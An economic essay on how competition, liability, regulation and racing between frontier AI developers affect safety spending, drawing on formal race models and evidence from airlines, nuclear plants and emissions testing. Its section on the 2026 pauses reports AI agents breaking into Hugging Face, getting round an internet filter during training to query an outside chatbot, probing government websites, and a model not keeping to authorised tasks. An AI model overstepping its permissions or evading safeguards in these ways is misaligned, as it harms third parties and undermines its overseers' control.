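| Client must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and client 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the client adds 0.25 of safety whatever the developer has done. A developer that did nothing would get only half the revenue from a product at 0.25, so it invests. With a floor of 0.4, the client has to reach 0.4 even if it starts from zero. The developer can then stop investing and still collect half the revenue from a product at 0.4. It gives up a little revenue but saves all its costs, so it makes slightly more profit. The client invests more than before, earns much less, and sells a less safe product.

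Laufer explains the effect with a hypothetical law in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* The law makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on their suppliers, who may relax their own checks because they know each restaurant has to inspect the ingredients anyway.

Only floors at or below the level the companies would have reached without a rule can make the product less safe. In the example, a floor under 0.375 changes nothing, one between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and a higher one makes it safer at the client's expense. With suitable floors on both companies, the product is twice as safe as with no rule and both companies earn more. They could not achieve this with a promise alone, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the client would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised. The law makes the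 promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The 2026 paper finds the same two effects when the companies also invest in performance, and proves that backfiring occurs across a broad class of cases with costs of this quadratic form. It never occurs when the floor applies to the developer alone. It can still occur when the companies negotiate how to share the revenue, but in those simulations the floors that backfire lie in a narrow range and do modest damage, while a wider range of rules benefits both companies. Laufer and colleagues present backfiring as a possibility that follows from the incentives, and did not measure the effect of any actual law.

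In Tsoy's model, a floor on clients never lowers safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the other paper's quadratic costs and to its omission of both explicit competition among clients and bargaining over fees. The effect of a weak floor depends on how a client responds when the developer cuts back on safety. Tsoy's clients aim for a total level of safety and already fill any gap below it, so a floor beneath that level gives the developer no new opportunity to cut back. The client in the table adds a fixed amount and fills the gap only when the law requires it to. Timing also matters in Tsoy's model, because a developer that cuts back before the bargaining has a worse AI model to sell and gets a lower fee.

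It is hard to say which assumption is closer to practice, but the answer may not matter for the most serious risks. Both models assume that the client's safety work can replace the developer's. However, Laufer notes in the article that a company making medical software cannot easily find weaknesses it has inherited from the underlying model. Nor can the company stop a thief from stealing the developer's weights. A rule that applied only to clients would leave such work undone even if every client complied, so Laufer and colleagues' case for putting some duties on developers is probably stronger than their mathematics suggests.

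### What the market leaves unpaid

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists market failures among the obstacles to managing AI risks. For frontier developers, these failures consist of four things that neither buyers nor investors pay for in full.

Harm to third parties is the most obvious kind that buyers don't pay to prevent. A fraudster who uses a model to write convincing messages to pensioners is satisfied with the product. The pensioners lose their savings and may never learn which model wrote the messages. If the developer builds a filter that stops him, it pays for the filter and loses his subscription, so it loses money by making the model safer. Competition among clients, which raises safety spending in Tsoy's model, would not protect the pensioners, because no client bears their loss.

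The market also underpays for safety research that rivals can copy. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of a method, now standard across the industry, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns to do what they prefer. Developers kept improving it partly for commercial reasons, because it also made chatbots more pleasant to use. Customers have less reason to pay for a method of finding out whether a model is concealing its aims. Suppose such a method costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $40 million in expected losses. It would be worth $200 million to the industry, yet no developer would pay for it alone. A developer that did pay could keep the method secret and advertise a safer product, but the public would still be exposed to the risks from the other four developers' systems.

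Developers also share a reputation, as Anthropic's warning to investors about a public backlash implied. Jarrell and Peltzman found that a recall hurt the shareholders of competing companies too, even though competitors could pick up the lost sales. Suppose one developer's accident set off a backlash that cost each of five developers $10 billion. When deciding how much to spend on safety, the careless developer would weigh its own $10 billion loss and ignore the others' $40 billion. If customers blamed only that developer and moved to its rivals, each developer would have more reason to be careful. Reputation therefore gives developers a stronger incentive to invest in safety when the public can tell them apart.

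Finally, some losses are larger than any company could pay for. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $500 billion of harm, its owners can lose at most $100 billion, so *b* cannot exceed 20%. With the risk curve from the earlier example, the developer would spend about $300 million on safety instead of the efficient $460 million, and the risk would be five times as high as at the efficient amount. Investors who also own shares in the banks and airlines that an attack would hit have some reason to want more safety spending, but a founder with most of his wealth in the developer does not. Reputation and liability also overlap, because a company can lose its value only once. If an accident would already drive away every customer, the threat of damages adds little incentive.

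## How a race between developers changes spending on safety

The example so far has assumed that a dollar of safety costs the developer one dollar. In a race it costs more, because engineers and computing power used to test a model cannot be used to improve it, and a rival may reach the customers first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rightly treats this pressure separately from external harm, since either can exist without the other. A monopolist can ignore harm to strangers, while a developer that pays for all the harm it causes can still lose its market by being slow.

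### What a lost lead costs

Suppose each dollar spent on safety also costs the developer one dollar in profit because some customers go to a faster rival. The developer now minimises 2*s* + *b* × *p(s)* × *H*, and stops adding to safety spending where −*p′(s)* × *b* × *H* = 2. With the earlier figures, it spends 100 × ln(5*b*) million dollars, or nothing if *b* is 20% or less.

| Share of the harm the developer bears | Spending without a race | Spending in a race | Remaining risk in a race | Spending plus expected harm in a race |
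|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $230 million | $161 million | 0.4% | $361 million |
| 50% | $161 million | $92 million | 0.8% | $492 million |
| 20% | $69 million | $0 | 2% | $1,000 million |
| 10% | $0 | $0 | 2% | $1,000 million |

Even a developer that bears all the harm spends too little on safety and leaves the risk at twice the efficient level. The last column leaves out the lost lead because the rival gains what the careful developer loses, so society as a whole loses nothing. If two developers spend the same amount on safety, neither pulls ahead, but each still expects to lose a dollar to the other if it spends one dollar more, so both stop at $161 million.

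Making developers pay for harm therefore does not by itself restore efficient spending. A court could get the developer to spend $230 million on safety only by charging it twice the harm. The developer's combined safety spending and expected damages would then rise from $361 million to $430 million, and it would abandon more projects that were worth building. The court would also have to know the value of the lost lead, which nobody has measured.

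Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, reach a similar conclusion about when to release a model. Each of two developers can release its model immediately or test it first. Without a rival, a developer makes the right choice if the share of the harm it bears equals the share of the benefit it receives. In the earlier example of a model worth $1 billion to the world and $300 million to its developer, that share would be 30%. With a rival, the same developer may release too early, because the first to release wins a larger share of the market. Choi and colleagues conclude that liability can align the developers' joint interest with the public's, but that something else has to reduce the advantage of being first.

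Some developers say they would rather go slower. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and that Amodei agreed. Companies give up nothing by saying this, but it is what one would expect them to say if they fear losing a lead.

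However, when a developer loses its lead to a more careless rival, the world becomes riskier. A developer that believes it is the most careful can treat this as a reason to hurry, and its rivals can reason the same way.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) provides the standard model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e*, the "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth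 0 to everyone.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, it had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance at

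*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because a team that seldom expects to win has less to fear from its own carelessness.

The table gives the probability of disaster that follows from the formulas when μ is 2 and losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1).

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
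| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about their own or each other's capability. A team takes risks to catch up if it knows it is weak, or to stay in front if it knows a rival is close. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, so halving the lead halves the precautions. The model is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low.

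Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated AI race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. People playing a game have much less at stake than a company does, so this is modest evidence about how developers behave.

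The finding about information concerns what rivals know about one another's capabilities, so it is not in itself an argument against making developers publish their precautions. However, a report on whether a model can design a weapon reveals both the developer's capabilities and its precautions.

### Gan's calculation

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies how fast developers go rather than how much they spend on safety. The two are related because delay is a form of safety investment, and may be the most expensive one. The paper considers three developers during a takeoff period, which begins with a model that automates AI engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers.

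Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a developer that slows down is better protected when it reaches each level of capability. However, it also spends longer exposed to the dangers of each level. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three developers.

Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) before a developer will accept it. Under a rule that sets the same pace for everyone, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A developer that decides alone needs a reduction of 0.75 points, because two thirds of the hazard its research creates falls on its rivals and it counts only the remaining third. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

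The developer also competes for a commercial prize, which makes up half of the industry's final value. A one-year lead multiplies the developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The developer therefore wants a further 7.5 points to accept the risk of falling behind, for a total of about 8.3, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
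|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They decide separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

(The 37 months are calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

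In the second row, the developer bears all the harm in the worked example. The risk falls by more than half but is still over five times as high as under the common rule. The two distortions strengthen each other, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives every reason to hurry three times as much weight relative to the hazard. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if the hazard externality has already been removed, for an average of 65%.

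"All the hazard" here means the loss to the three developers. Gan leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what consumers would gain from having better models sooner. The common rule is therefore the best pace for the developers, which could differ from the best pace for society.

Forcing every developer to spend more on safety helps, but much less than holding them all to a common pace. If the safety share rises from 5% to 10% of computing power, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 67.5%. At 25% it falls to 53.6%, while a common pace with the same safety share lowers it to 4.1%. Part of the benefit disappears because developers respond by racing harder. With more safety research under way, an extra month of delay prevents less harm, so they raise capability research from 50% to 75%.

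Gan's model probably exaggerates that response because it leaves out developers' revenue during the takeoff period. A developer that puts 25% of its computing power into safety and 75% into capability has none left to serve customers. A company such as Anthropic could not do this because it depends on revenue from its customers' usage.

Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord could reduce risk by improving safety work, but it doesn't limit the speed of development, so each developer would gain as much as before from getting ahead.

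The race disappears if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, because nobody can then get ahead and everyone's research adds to the same hazard. Gan concedes that in practice developers publish late and incompletely, and that foreign rivals would also read the findings.

### How the results depend on the assumptions

Gan presents the inputs as assumptions for a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and makes the contest just strong enough to produce that figure. The calculation shows that if developers faced a 75% chance of ruin and went that fast anyway, impatience and indifference to their rivals' losses would not be enough to explain it. Because its inputs are assumed, it cannot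 show that developers really race for a prize.

They might instead believe that the risk is much lower. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average, and the hazard externality explains more than half. Below about 12%, the contest is no longer needed to explain the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, but these also cover slower futures, and Gan argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher. A lower true risk weakens the case for aiming policy at the race and strengthens the case for making developers bear more of the harm.

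The results also depend on other inputs. If a lead counted for half as much in the contest, racing developers would take 29 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The broad result still holds if the takeoff period is 36 months. If it is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed speed, and developers race even faster at the original strength.

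The direction of these results is more believable than their size. A common rule that leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research would almost halt that research, and it's hard to imagine companies following it for nearly six years.

### Whether more rivals make the race worse

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens when an industry's fixed resources are split among more companies. The companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. With more companies, a larger share of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

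When more than a critical number of companies are racing to build AGI, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Below the critical number, giving each company more resources can make AGI safer and bring it sooner, because the company can put resources into both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few companies. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk.

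Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of developers, although in that model each newcomer brings its own computing power. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, each developer may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two competing companies develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

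A monopoly can still be unsafe. In the worked example, a developer that bears 10% of the harm spends nothing on safety, whether or not it is in a race. There are also some good arguments for having more rivals.

Competition can weaken the incentive to cut safety by making the prize for being first smaller. A wheat farmer gains almost nothing by harvesting a day before the neighbours, and if AI models were as interchangeable as wheat, no developer would cut safety to be first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a smaller prize in the model of Armstrong and colleagues by supposing that the winner has promised part of its prize to good causes. If the winner gave away half, and its rivals valued the donations as much as a victory of their own, enmity would halve. For the five fully informed teams in the table, the probability of disaster would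 fall from 67% to 45%.

But adding rivals shrinks the prize only if it also makes a lead less valuable. In Gan's model, the winner takes the same prize however many developers compete, and each newcomer is another company to take it from. Choi and colleagues argue that a lead in AI may last because customers' use of a model supplies data to improve it, a better model helps to build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch. However, Anthropic believes the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, which suggests that no lead has yet been decisive. That could change if AI does more of the work of improving AI.

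Competition also lets buyers switch to a safer developer. Suppose customers can see how safe a model is, so that each dollar spent on safety gains the developer 50 cents of profit from its rivals instead of losing it a dollar. A developer that bears 10% of the harm then spends $69 million on safety instead of nothing. One that bears all the harm spends $300 million, which is more than the efficient amount. Competition for customers can therefore raise or lower spending on safety, depending on whether customers notice safety or speed.

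An ordoliberal would also object to the power of a single developer, even a careful one, because neither customers nor governments could easily discipline it. Choi and colleagues add that if banks and hospitals all rely on a few AI systems, one fault could disrupt them together. Having more developers spreads this risk only if their models have different faults, and models built by similar methods may share the same ones. Similar models can also make developers too cautious, since each may wait for another to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe.

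The effect of a race on safety spending depends largely on who suffers when a careless developer fails. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of an AI race, the risk falls only on the developer that ignored safety. A careful rival would survive and could take over the market, so having several developers would be a safeguard. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that a disaster hits everyone, and finds that developers race however large the disaster would be. Gan's model gives a less extreme result. The disaster is also shared, but a developer that slows down removes some of the danger to itself, so a larger hazard gives it more reason to wait.

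Under the assumptions, competition tends to reduce everyday faults, such as a misquoted refund policy, because customers notice them and can switch to a rival. Customers cannot see a small risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe would harm careful developers too, so the effect of another rival on that risk depends mainly on how much the winner takes. A merger between two leading developers could therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe while making their chatbots less reliable.

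## Safety under competition in practice

Economists have studied how competition affects safety in several industries with much longer records than AI. All of these industries were also subject to some regulation and legal liability, so the studies show the effect of competition when those are already in place.

### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 the US government decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then removed most of these controls but kept the safety rules, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. Critics feared that cheaper fares would leave too little money for maintenance.

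Flying continued to get safer after airline deregulation, despite fears that it would become more dangerous. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that accidents per million flights fell by 54% between the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after, in line with the earlier trend. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%, though one would expect them to increase if airlines had skimped on maintenance.

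Passengers on new airlines faced a risk of 1 in 870,000 per flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. However, only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had one, so much of the difference could be due to chance.

An industry can also become safer on average while its weaker members cut corners. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested this with data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin made it less likely that an accident had caused the low profit. Rose also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected all airlines in a given year.

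Airlines with higher margins had fewer accidents. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference between airlines, was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate, or 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. That comparison makes it unlikely that the link exists simply because good managers produce both profits and safety.

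The effect seems to come from small and medium-sized airlines. In data on minor incidents from 1981 to 1986, a profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at the smallest airlines in the sample. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Rose warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents, which would make them look less safe than careless ones. Any comparison of AI developers by the incidents they disclose would have the same problem.

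A later study by Madsen, however, found that American airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, where he worked. The study covered 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. One explanation is that managers are most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would get them to their target. If so, a company close to a financial goal may pose a greater safety risk than one in obvious trouble.

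Airlines have strong private reasons to avoid crashes, which kill their customers and staff and destroy expensive aircraft. Passengers can't inspect an engine, but insurers, pilots and the FAA know a good deal about how an airline operates. Even so, the economist Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, and argues that market failures leave the mainstream airlines offering much the same level of it. The good record since 1978 therefore shows that competition on fares can coexist with safety under a strong safety regulator, but not that passengers would have secured the same result by shopping around.

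### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

The risk from a nuclear plant is closer to the one that worries AI researchers, because most of the victims of a serious accident would be strangers. From the late 1990s, about half of America's commercial reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that stayed with the utilities. Anything that affected the whole industry, such as a new federal rule, should have affected both groups.

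If anything, safety improved at the reactors in competitive markets. Fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction all became less frequent, and workers received less radiation. The reactors also produced more electricity, which might have been expected to cause more accidents. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

In an article on the study, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners were more careful because a shutdown cost them more. As an invented example, if a 1,000-megawatt reactor earned $30 more than its running costs on each megawatt-hour, an outage would cost the owner $720,000 a day, or about $22 million a month. A utility whose regulator set prices to cover its costs had less to lose. Better maintenance therefore benefited both the owner and the neighbours.

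Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged the size of the improvement. After correcting what they saw as errors in the data and method, they found much smaller and less statistically significant effects on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Lei and Tsai's results show no sign that competition made reactors less safe, but they weaken the claim that it made them safer.

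Other industries give similar grounds for cautious optimism. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a review of American aviation and railways and British nuclear power that found no evidence that deregulation had led to widespread safety lapses.

None of these studies measures the risk of a catastrophe directly. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a large one. That is plausible for faults in pumps and valves, but less so for a rare combination of events that has never occurred. Hausman also stresses that the explanation depends on a regulator able to close an unsafe plant. When an inspector finds a dangerous fault, the regulator can close the plant, and the owner loses income immediately, before the fault has hurt anybody.

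Liability adds less to the incentive to invest in safety. According to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987), federal law then required about $660 million in financial protection for commercial nuclear plants. A severe accident could cost far more. Hausman accepts that limited liability gives owners too little reason to be careful, and expects the incentive to be weakest at a plant about to close, which has few future profits to protect.

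### Emissions tests and lenient garages

Competition had the opposite effect on vehicle emissions tests in New York State, which licenses private garages to test cars. A driver whose car pollutes too much would usually rather get a pass than pay for an expensive repair, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage the driver chooses.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates after allowing for a car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points, so roughly one more car passed for every 100 that should have failed.

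The effect is small, and busy districts might differ from quiet ones in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where cheating would be easier or more profitable. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but the car must then be driven for a while before all its self-checks are ready again. Cars from 1996–2000 can pass with two checks unready, and newer cars with no more than one, so this trick works better on older cars. The table gives the effects implied by the study's estimates.

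| Group | Change in pass rate for each further competitor |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.25 percentage points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Established facilities | +0.07 |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |

Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, so a garage had less to gain by pleasing them. Pass rates at facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles also did not rise with local competition. Together, these comparisons make deliberate leniency by far the most likely explanation.

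Garages could earn far more from keeping a customer than from the test itself. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, while servicing and repairing a single car could bring in more than $2,000 a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, with at least one at every facility, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The threat of these penalties evidently did not remove the incentive to pass cars.

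The fixed price may have made matters worse, since a new garage could not attract customers with a discount. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market of many small companies need not lead to misconduct, for example if companies respond to newcomers by specialising. But the New York study suggests that competition can weaken any safeguard that the paying customer dislikes. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions on an AI model protects people other than the user, as an emissions test protects people other than the driver, and some of the users it annoys can try another developer.

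### Selling safe cars

Car companies had a better chance of making money from safety, because a seat belt protects the buyer. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) describes two well-known cases with opposite outcomes. In its 1956 safety campaign, Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9, but the campaign gave it no advantage over Chevrolet. Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959, let other companies copy it, and became one of the best-known car brands in the world.

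The Ford story is weak evidence that safety doesn't sell. Chevrolet was already ahead before the campaign, building about 1.70 million cars in the 1955 model year to Ford's 1.45 million. In the 1956 model year, Chevrolet's production fell by about 8% and Ford's by only 3%. Too much else changed, including styling and prices, to credit the campaign with Ford's smaller decline, but the figures give little reason to think that safety drove buyers away.

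Volvo's success also proves less than it seems to. Volvo first made the belts standard in its home region, and it built its reputation for safety over decades with many other features. A company can profit from being the safest choice for cautious buyers while most of the market buys something else. Federal law required seat belts in new American cars from 1968, but fewer than one in six Americans wore them in the early 1980s, before states began requiring people to wear them.

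Buyers could see whether a car had seat belts, but they could not judge how it would behave in a crash until the government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s. Liability was also weak in the early years. In 1966 one federal appeals court held that a carmaker had no duty to make a crash survivable. Another reached the opposite conclusion in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), and American courts remained divided for years.

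The market has also protected people inside cars much better than people outside them. *Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) estimates that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 47%. A buyer who chooses a heavy car for safety therefore makes other people less safe. Similarly, an AI developer could win customers by protecting their data while doing little to stop them from using its model to harm others.

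### Promises that depend on rivals

AI specialists tend to be pessimistic about competition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. The experts rated the severity of competition between developers or states at 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous AI capabilities. They gave it a 16.6% probability of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as before. With practical safeguards in place, it was no longer among the five risks they put above 10%. These figures are opinions rather than measured frequencies, but developers' own documents show that rivals influence their safety commitments.

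In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risk has actually changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

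The clause works a little like a shop's promise to match any competitor's price, which can discourage price cuts because competitors know their advantage won't last. A developer thinking of releasing a risky model might likewise hold back if it expected OpenAI to follow. But if it went ahead anyway, the public would face two models with weaker safeguards instead of one. OpenAI also decides itself whether the conditions hold, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

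Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had promised since 2023 that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this unconditional promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

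There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a pause by the most careful developer could leave more careless rivals in front. However, the revised promise applies mainly when a developer has a long lead and can pause without losing many customers. A developer that is level with its rivals is most tempted to hurry, and is now free to do so. Anthropic believes its rivals are close, so the promise may seldom apply.

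The revision may also have had reasons other than competition. Tests often can't show whether a model has become dangerous enough to require a pause, and Congress had passed no law holding rivals to the same rule. Investors may have disliked an open-ended promise to stop work, although nothing in the policy shows that an upcoming share sale influenced it.

Other evidence concerns how much time and computing power developers give to safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4 in 2023. Its sources, who were anonymous, blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, which could be true, since less testing time doesn't have to mean worse testing. Arbel adds that OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the computing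 power it had secured to a safety team, which received only 1% or 2%. If so, OpenAI fell far short of a commitment that customers had no way to check.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers also slowed down in 2026, even though competition should have discouraged it. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an attack that may still have legal consequences. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

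A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an agent that got round an internet filter during training on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

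Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then postponed training its next frontier model. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down.

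These decisions are hard to reconcile with a race so intense that no company can wait. They also suggest that a written policy may be a poor guide to what a company will do, since Anthropic delayed its next model only months after giving itself more freedom to continue. But the pauses were short, and several came soon after a publicly known failure. When rivals have similar failures in the same summer, each also loses less by stopping, because the others are busy with their own repairs.

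Some of the caution made ordinary commercial sense. A business that lets an agent work on its computers does not want the agent to attack something else. If GPT-6.1 Astra often exceeded its instructions, it was a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI had reason to withhold it even if the company cared only about its customers. A developer also risks its own systems when it trains a model that can get past its controls. These reasons would not lead a company to delay a model that obeyed every instruction, including those of a user who wanted to build a weapon.

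Fear of regulators also fits the timing. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several developers. Stopping voluntarily might persuade officials that stricter rules were unnecessary. It might also help in court, because a company that carries on unchanged after a serious incident can hardly claim it did not know the danger.

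Pressure from staff may also have mattered. Developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom chose the work because they worry about AI. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. His departure shows that some employees were unhappy, but not that their views caused any particular pause.

A coming share sale gives a company reasons both to take risks and to avoid them. Anthropic needed to show investors rapid growth, and Madsen's findings on airlines suggest that a company close to a financial target may take more risks. But a disaster just before the sale could ruin it, and a company that misleads investors about known dangers risks being sued. The public record is not enough to separate the effects of these motives. It also leaves out any tests that developers quietly shortened and any pauses they considered and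 rejected.

### What carries over to AI

Airlines and nuclear plants stayed safe under competition because their owners lost money when something went wrong and because a regulator could stop them before it did. Garages that tested car emissions had the opposite incentive, since they lost customers when they failed polluting cars. Frontier developers face both kinds of incentive, often with the same model. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the developer soon hears about it and may lose business, much as a nuclear plant's owner loses money when a reactor pump breaks. But when a model gives a stranger useful advice about a pathogen, the user is satisfied and other people bear the risk, as they do when a garage passes a polluting car.

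If Rose's airline result carries over to AI, a developer that is short of cash deserves closer inspection than a profitable one. Even the largest frontier developers could run short, because they have huge fixed commitments and depend on rapid growth. Their size may therefore protect them less than it protected the big airlines, whose profits had no clear link to accidents in Rose's data.

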